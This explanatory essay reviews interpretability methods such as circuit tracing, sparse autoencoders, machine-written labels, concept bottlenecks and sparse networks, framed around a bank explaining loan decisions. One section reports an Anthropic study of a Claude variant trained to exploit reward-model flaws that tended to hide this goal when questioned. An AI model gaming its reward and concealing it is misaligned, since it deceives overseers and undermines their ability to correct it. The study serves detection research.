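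A forest's output jumps, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. But the output can change only at the cut-offs in the forest's questions. The bank's forest has 511,500 questions about 30 inputs, or about 17,000 per input. Running one query in each gap between neighbouring cut-offs shows exactly how the applicant's result depends on that input. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for a larger forest, this would take about ten seconds for one input and five minutes for all 30. Testing every combination of values would take about two days for one pair of inputs and more than two years for all 435 pairs. The bank can give exact answers about changes to a single input, but for combinations it needs a narrower question or a more efficient search.

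### Measures of faithfulness that conflict

Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2022. Researchers still use them, but some recent work questions whether faithfulness is a single property. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight measures and shows that some can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

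Two of the measures are sufficiency, which is how far the model's score falls when it gets only the inputs the explanation names, and comprehensiveness, which is how far the score falls when those inputs are removed. Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives an applicant with savings, a steady job and a clean record a 90 per cent chance of approval. It would give her 60 per cent if it had only her savings, or her savings and one of the other two inputs. It would give her 90 per cent if it had both her job and her record, but only 20 per cent if it had just one of them.

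| Explanation | Chance with only this input | Chance without this input |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of her savings" | 60% | 90% |
| "Because of her steady job" | 20% | 60% |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. "Because of her savings" could mean that her savings were enough to support the approval or that they were necessary for it, so people have to decide which claim they are testing.

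In American lending, this choice has legal consequences. A lender that refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved one, uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

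Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong for the applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to her risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed. If the figure for her credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

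Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss reasons for a refusal. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither is counted as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't find a rule that resolves this, but they argue that the approved applicant in the comparison should be one who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where the refused applicant fell short.

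### When a language model explains itself

Rudin's solution to all these difficulties is to use a readable model. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticisms of post-hoc explanation but points out that "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree".

A language model can write an explanation of its own output. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested such explanations on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. They were less faithful than explanations from separate post-hoc methods. Some explanations proposed a change to the records that should reverse the decision. The models' own proposals had validity scores of 0.63 to 0.81, against 0.82 to 1 for post-hoc methods and for hybrids of post-hoc methods and self-explanation. These results cover only one narrow task,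 but a bank that uses a language model to read loan applications should test the model's stated reasons in the same way, by making the change an explanation proposes and running the model again.

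## Inspecting parts of a large language model

Researchers can check a language model's account of its own reasoning against the calculation inside it. When people ask Claude, a model made by Anthropic, how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude actually used a different method, in which one path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. Researchers could find these paths only with special tools, and reading the tools' output takes hours even for a short question.

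### Neurons and features

The smallest part of a language model that people usually try to read is a neuron, a unit like those in the bank's small network. The number it outputs is its activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and reads the passages where the activation is highest. GPT-2 XL, an early model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. Spending one minute on each would take 5,120 hours, or about 2.6 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A regulator's team of five could finish in about six months.

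But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call such neurons polysemantic. They give one likely reason as superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. If that's right, the regulator's team would end up with 307,200 descriptions of mixtures of concepts.

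A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the mixtures. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It describes the activity at one point in the model as a combination of internal features, of which there are usually far more than neurons but only a few are active at once. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from those few. Training keeps down the sum

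reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features.

Here λ works much like the penalty per leaf in a decision tree. With a higher λ, a person has fewer active features to read, but those features reproduce the model less accurately.

Researchers also choose how many features the tool has. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment at Anthropic that split 512 neurons into between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, Ameisen and colleagues trained versions of a related tool with between 300,000 and 30 million features. The 30 million is the size of the largest version of the tool, and nobody knows how many concepts the model has. At a minute per feature, a person would need 250 working years to read 30 million features, and more than 8,000 to read the billion that Amodei thought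 even a small model might contain.

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model produced it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so its features can replace the layer. In their "cross-layer" version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons, which shortens the chains of features that a reader has to follow.

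The researchers replace the neurons with the transcoder's features and call the result a replacement model. Like the bank's eight-leaf tree, it is a surrogate, but it also roughly imitates the intermediate steps, not just the final output. In a test on an 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher.

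### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such a replacement model to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to this one word. They made it as follows:

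1. Run the sentence through the original model, and record the output of every layer of neurons. Also record the attention patterns, which determine how much information the model moves from one word to another.
2. Find the transcoder features that are active. There are typically about a hundred per token, so about 1,000 for this sentence.
3. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity, add an error node that stands for the difference.
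4. Keep the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little effect on the answer. This is called pruning.
6. Read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label them, and put those with similar roles into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

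Because the attention patterns are fixed, contributions add up. The table uses invented numbers for a feature that makes the model more likely to answer "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error nodes | | | 3 |
| Total | | | 12 |

In this example, error nodes, which nobody can interpret, contribute 3, a quarter of the total. A reader can trace the 6 from "Texas" back to "Dallas" but cannot trace the 3 any further, because error nodes have no incoming connections. Pruning can also mislead the reader. If it removed the "Dallas" feature's small direct contribution, the model would appear to always go through "Texas".

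The real graph shows both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both groups push the model towards "Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

With default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes from a graph and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make the diagrams in the papers, the researchers simplified the graphs further by grouping nodes by hand. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could handle every case.

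### Changing the features to test the graph

The graph describes the replacement model, which always gives the same answer as the original model because the error nodes make up any difference. The answers would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so a match doesn't show that the graph describes the original model accurately. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing the original model's activity in ways that correspond to the features.

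When researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized sentence about Dallas would not explain that result. Replacements that weren't American states sometimes had to be applied more strongly, which may mean they fit the circuit less well.

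These tests show that the "Texas" step matters, but they can't show that the graph is complete. Some of the agreement between the tests and the graph comes from the method. To suppress a feature, the researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Even experiments that suppress a model's features can be hard to interpret. When a model was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers.

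### Hours for a short prompt

Anthropic said in March 2025 that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. This fits the size of the graphs, since reading 300 nodes at a minute each takes five hours. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to measure precisely. They published examples that succeeded, which they call a biased sample.

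If a graph takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, each graph that gives satisfying insight takes about 12 hours of work. A bank that drew one graph for each of 10,000 applicants a year would need 15 full-time readers, who would get satisfying insight into about 2,500 of the applications. Each graph also explains only one token, so graphs for every token of a 100-token refusal letter would take 300 hours, although many of them would probably overlap. Applications with bank statements and letters attached can also run to thousands of words, and Anthropic says prompts of that length need better methods.

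The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one word to another. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. An applicant's name could affect a loan decision in the same way and hardly appear in the graph.

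Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method. They published their results on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features of openly available models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing graphs. By 2026, Neuronpedia listed autoencoders for many newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, so a regulator could start from existing tools if the bank used one of these models.

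Reading the graphs is still the slow part. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to automate it, but reports only medium confidence in the results for short factual prompts on a small model, and low confidence for larger models or long chains of reasoning.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They trace circuits directly through the neurons, which are part of the original model, so nobody has to train an imperfect copy of them first. This suggests that autoencoders may be unnecessary for tracing circuits, though a person still has to work out what each neuron in the circuit does.

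### Labels written by machines

Hardly anyone can spend 250 working years reading features, so researchers have language models write the labels. OpenAI published an influential method in 2023:

1. GPT-4 gets passages in which a neuron was highly active, with the activation for every token, and writes a short label.
2. A language model gets the label and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation for every token.
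3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

One way to score the label is by how much of the variation it captures:

score = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

Suppose GPT-4 gives a neuron the label "money that somebody owes". The table shows invented activations for six words.

| Word | Actual activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| debt | 8 | 8 |
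| overdraft | 6 | 8 |
| late | 4 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| garden | 0 | 0 |

The average activation is 3, the squared prediction errors add up to 20, and the squared distances from the average add up to 62. The score is therefore 1 − 20/62, or about 68 per cent. But the label omits the neuron's response to "late", which a bank would want to know about if it were checking how the model treats late payers.

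When OpenAI applied its method to GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Many researchers took results like this as evidence that individual neurons were the wrong units to interpret.

Researchers who looked more closely at features often found them much vaguer than their labels, according to *The Story So Far*, an overview from September 2026. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, covers a more worrying result, that autoencoders also found seemingly interpretable features in networks with random parameters. One participant accepts the result but attributes part of it to the automated labelling.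 Sensible labels are therefore weak evidence about what a trained network has learned, as are the saliency maps that hardly changed when researchers scrambled the model.

### Cammarata's essay and the replies

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's automated labelling project, now thinks that the field misread its early evidence. On 15 October 2026, he published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", arguing that most neurons in modern models have one main meaning and that people had missed it because of poor tools and poor explanations. (He works at Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability, so he has a stake in the answer.)

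Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. A 2020 paper that he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of cats and cars. He now says that it responds to V shapes, which occur in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a new label should also predict how the neuron responds to other things. The V-shape label does this fairly well. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

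In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the essay's description of a language model neuron that responded mainly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. He calls a related pattern "recursive generalization", in which a neuron with one meaning gradually adds related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

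His estimates are much higher than the 1.7 per cent from 2023:

| Model | Estimate in the essay or in reports on it |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, preliminary audit | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

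The 90 per cent figure comes from a different test on a different and much newer model than the 1.7 per cent figure, so the two don't show that interpretability rose. The Hindustan Times reports the 70 per cent for GPT-2 XL, the same model as the 1.7 per cent, but having "one main meaning" is a different standard from having a label that predicts half of the variation. The neuron for "money that somebody owes" might count as having one main meaning, with "late" as an offshoot. Chance could move an estimate from 500 neurons by about four points either way, but how the sample was judged matters much more.

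Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports a further objection, which would apply even if Cammarata were right about every neuron. A person may understand only part of what a neuron does, and two neurons can together do something that neither does alone. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

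Others were much more excited. One OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi considers it an important update but thinks the hype was excessive. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the essay but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says a technical companion paper will give more detail. That paper had not been published when IBTimes UK covered the dispute in October, and in early November HeadTopics described the findings as unverified and not peer-reviewed. Until other researchers can see how he chose the neurons and judged their meanings, the 90 per cent figure is best treated as one researcher's estimate.

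### What a reader of labels takes on trust

A typical label on Neuronpedia is the single word "clamping", which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model, wrote for one of about 65,000 features in an autoencoder for Qwen3-32B. A regulator who reads only these machine-written labels has to trust that Gemini interpreted the examples correctly and that one word is enough. "Clamping" could refer to a tool in a workshop, a surgeon closing an artery, or a program limiting a number to a range.

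She also has to trust that the examples were representative. The page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in total. If the feature also responds to a phrase that occurs at random once in ten million tokens, there is only about a 19 per cent chance that the passages contain it. If they don't, no labelling model, however good, could mention the phrase.

An accurate label can still emphasize the wrong aspect of a feature. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. That focus hardly matters for finding the state's capital, but it could matter a lot in a question about Texan courts.

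Spot checks can limit the first of these risks. In five hours, the regulator could check 300 randomly chosen labels, spending a minute comparing each with the text that activates the feature. If she finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the labels would fail the same check, though with 30 million features that could still mean nearly 300,000 wrong labels. If she finds 30 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 7 and 14 per cent, and she shouldn't rely on any single label without looking at the feature herself.

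People can convince themselves that almost any label fits a page of examples, so it would help to mix in some false labels, taken from other features, without telling the checker. If the checker accepts many of these, the check is too lenient.

Checking labels at random gives little information about the few on which a conclusion depends. If a graph of a loan decision rests on 30 features, somebody should check all 30 labels, which takes an hour at two minutes each. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar. They sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. The checker should also look at text from the bank's own applications, since a feature that seems to respond to gardening on the open web may respond to something else in a loan file.

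### Ruling out a harmful behaviour

Partial inspection has found hidden behaviour at least once. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The model tended not to reveal its goal when people asked, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for these flaws that were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. In one test, the model answered a question about law schools and then, in 42 per cent of samples, added advice to call the emergency number if the user witnessed a crime. Suppressing the features reduced this to 6 per cent.

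The researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, just as Ribeiro and colleagues knew about their classifier's flaw when they picked the wolf and husky images. The features also explained only part of the model's behaviour. When the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, most of the influence towards that answer came through other paths, although suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

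Amodei argues that better methods could let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, and set limits on the range of its possible errors. He adds that being unable to see inside models is a legal obstacle to using them in areas such as mortgage lending. Cammarata sees reason to expect progress because each neuron that people understand constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that matters most.

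Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about what their own method can do now. They say there is a very significant likelihood that it would miss an important mechanism, so a search that finds no problem should reduce suspicion only very modestly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and that an inspection would find it a quarter of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance is still

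0.10 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.10 × 0.25) ≈ 7.7 per cent.

If the inspection would find a harmful mechanism nine times in ten, the chance that the model contains one would fall to about 1.1 per cent when the inspection finds nothing. The detection rate of a quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often the method finds harmful mechanisms. The rate is probably lower for a mechanism that operates only on unusual prompts.

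A complete search is much harder if it has to cover combinations of neurons, as Nanda points out. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. At a minute each, reading them would take about 393,000 working years, and a harmful combination might involve more than two neurons. Most pairs don't matter, and researchers can ignore many of them by measuring which features are active together in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues use a score of this kind to remove misleading connections from their global picture of a model. But the score is zero for any two features never active together in the sample, so it would also remove a dangerous pair that occurs only in rare situations.

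Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models by the time of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, but he still thinks partial inspection is worthwhile. The introduction to the interview suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time could be good enough, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Even then, if each concept were detected independently, a reader would see every concept in a three-concept plan only about half the time ((0.9 × 0.9)³ ≈ 53 per cent).

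*The Story So Far* reports that attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. A bank that wants to know whether a language model penalizes applicants from certain neighbourhoods should therefore test the model directly by changing the addresses on 1,000 applications, as with the forest. Inspection is more useful when the bank doesn't know what to test. If a graph shows that a feature for military service contributes to a refusal, the bank can test the effect of military service in the same way.

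## Training large networks with readable parts

Researchers can also train a large network so that people can read part of it, rather than only look for features in a network that is already trained. The readable part helps make the network's predictions, whereas a surrogate only imitates them. The rest of the network remains a black box, so the explanation is still partial.

### Predicting through named concepts

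A concept bottleneck model is a network that first scores a list of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gives the example of judging the severity of a patient's arthritis from an X-ray. One part of the model, *g*, turns the X-ray *x* into scores for concepts such as bone spurs. Another part, *f*, turns the scores into a severity, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

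Suppose *f* is the formula

severity = 0.5 + 1.5 × bone spurs + 2 × narrowed joint,

and *g* gives a patient 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint. The severity is 0.5 + 1.35 + 0.4 = 2.25, which a doctor can check in seconds. If she looks at the X-ray and finds no spurs, she can set that score to 0, and the severity falls to 0.9. But she can't see why the model scored bone spurs at 0.9, because *g* is an ordinary image network.

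Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, *f* learns from the correct concept labels in the training data. In the sequential version, *g* is trained first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and training minimizes prediction error + λ × concept error, so a low λ allows less accurate concepts in return for better predictions. All three versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

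### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't mention. The table shows four equally common kinds of patient in an invented example.

| Bone spurs | Score for bone spurs | Severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.85 | No |
| No | 0.15 | Yes |
| No | 0.05 | No |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. Knowing whether a patient has spurs doesn't help predict severity here, since half the patients with spurs and half of those without have severe arthritis. Yet *f* can get every case right by learning that 0.95 and 0.15 mean "severe". Researchers call this leakage. Leakage also makes the doctor's corrections unreliable. If she confirms the second patient's spurs by raising the score from 0.85 to 1, the model will probably switch to "severe", although she only confirmed that the patient has spurs.

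*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

*H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *y* is the outcome, *c* the yes-or-no concepts, *ĉ* the scores, and *H* the remaining uncertainty in bits. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the example, the yes-or-no concept leaves one bit and the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit, the maximum for an outcome with two possibilities.

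Scores can also leak information about other concepts, so the score for bone spurs might partly reflect a narrowed joint. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a reader then can't treat a score as the probability that the concept is present. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that a model could be highly accurate even when its concepts were uninformative.

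According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage disappears if the model learns the concepts separately from the task and rounds them to yes or no before *f* receives them. In the example, the model would then have to guess. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let extra information bypass the concepts, and their predictions can get substantially worse without it. The designer often has to choose between a list of concepts, which may be very long, that covers everything the task needs and a model that is less readable than it looks.

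This may be why later reports are less favourable than the original paper. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) says that concept bottlenecks still predict less well than standard image models, even when other models supply the concept labels, and that those labels can be unreliable. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, although its test relied on post-hoc explanations.

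### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies the idea to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The paper is by Guide Labs' own team, so the results below are the developer's.

To build the list of concepts, Steerling's developers had a language model tag 44 million passages of text. They grouped about 14 million different tags into some 33,600 topics, then added concepts for tone, references to demographic groups, and safety, for a total of 33,732. Another model used this list to label the training text, and Steerling learned to predict those labels along with the missing words. Steerling also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, which are trained to capture whatever the named ones don't.

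For each token, the main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. A concept module splits it into

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*,

where *k* comes from the named concepts, *u* from the unnamed ones, and *ε* is a residual. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of 4,096 numbers, *w*. The model scores a token by multiplying *h* and *w* number by number and adding up the products, written *h*·*w*. The score therefore splits in the same way:

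*h*·*w* = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *ε*·*w*.

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. The table shows invented figures for the token "refused" in a letter from the bank.

| Source | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer credit" | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| "Formal tone" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 other named concepts | | | 0.8 |
| 128 unnamed concepts | | | 4.9 |
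| Residual | | | 1.1 |
| Total | | | 10.0 |

The contributions always add up exactly to the score because Madsen and colleagues define *ε* as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the residual makes up any difference, as the error nodes do in an attribution graph. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Whether the split is useful depends on how much of the score the named concepts account for and whether their names are right.

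### The share without a name

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a score as

(|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*|) / (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*| + |*ε*·*w*|).

Named and unnamed concepts together contributed an average of 87.6 per cent before the model was trained to follow instructions and 89.3 per cent afterwards, which leaves 10.7 per cent for the residual. These combined figures don't show how much passes through the unnamed channel. In the invented letter, the named concepts contribute 4.0 and the unnamed ones 4.9, for a share of 89 per cent, but contributions of 0.1 and 8.8 would give the same share. A bank that buys such a model should ask for the two figures separately.

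People can name some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages, and one for broken Unicode characters. These names need the same checks as labels for any other feature found after training.

The residual was a later compromise. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a design without one, in which every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because models without it lost too much capability. Guide Labs' announcement of its model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These findings can both be true because the announcement describes removing the residual from a finished model,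 while the decision to keep it came from experiments with smaller models.

### Testing the concept labels

To test the labels, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concepts. They found a recognizable concept in 55 per cent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 per cent, and only noise in 17 per cent.

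In the second stage, eight people rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Steerling's label, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Label written by a person in the first stage | 3.50 |
| Label of a different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Label of a neighbouring concept in the library's classification | 2.08 |

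The machine-written labels did well, but the study covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1 per cent of the library. It tested whether the labels fit the training text, but a label can fit the text and still poorly describe what the concept does inside the model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues took a sample of concepts and had a language model compare each label with the tokens its concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means that a significant number of the tokens are off-topic.

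Leakage is also possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Early in training, they often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels, which discourages leakage, but they phased this out. They also penalized overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, but their measure of overlap still rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

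Changing a concept shows whether it has the effect its label suggests. When the researchers first tried to steer the model by adding a concept's numbers to its activity, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the requested concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25. Writing quality was only 1.06, compared with 1.59 when they described the concept in the prompt of the earlier version instead.

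### What the concepts cost

The concept module accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. With the same library, that share would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept uses two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling, unless the developers compressed them as they did the unnamed ones.

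To test whether concepts limit a model's performance as it grows, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module. In models that predict the next token, ten times as much computing reduced the prediction error by about 13 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. In models like Steerling, which fill in missing tokens block by block, the reductions were 11 and 15 per cent. They describe the difference as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability doesn't grow with scale. They don't claim that concepts make models improve faster. The concept library is the same size in every model and makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest, which puts small models with concepts at a disadvantage.

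The paper says its experiments span three orders of magnitude of computing, but the budgets it lists for each kind of model differ only by a factor of 17 to 31. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these runs. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the researchers' main formula predicted from the small models. The paper compares Steerling with other developers' models rather than with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept module, which would be a direct test. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks before instruction training and six partly different ones afterwards.

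| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Before instruction training they averaged 57.8, so Steerling was about 11 per cent behind, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, Steerling was 26 per cent behind, and this is the version most people would use. The developers also hid too many words from the model late in training and gave it too little mathematics and code, which explains some of the gap. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

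### Networks with few connections

Steerling's concepts appear only after the main network has run, and the layers below them are no easier to read than those of any other model. A different approach makes all the layers simpler by removing most of the connections. A weight is a parameter that sets the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero means there is no connection. One simple way to train such a network is to keep only the largest weights after every step and set the others to zero.

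In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse networks with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of each network as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. If a person needs a minute to read each connection, a circuit with 800 connections in an ordinary network would take over 13 hours, while a sparse circuit with 50 would take 50 minutes.

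The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit and keeping everything else. Performance on the task dropped severely, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, but a larger circuit takes longer to read, so the reader's time still limits how faithful the explanation can be.

Sparse networks are somewhat less capable than ordinary ones and waste computing power. The chips that run neural networks are fastest at multiplying full tables of numbers, so setting scattered weights to zero saves little time. If one weight in 100 is nonzero, a network with 10 million nonzero weights could take about as much computing to run as an ordinary one with a billion weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, says only that such models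 retain "some" language ability. None of the sparse models in these two studies is a realistic choice for reading loan applications.

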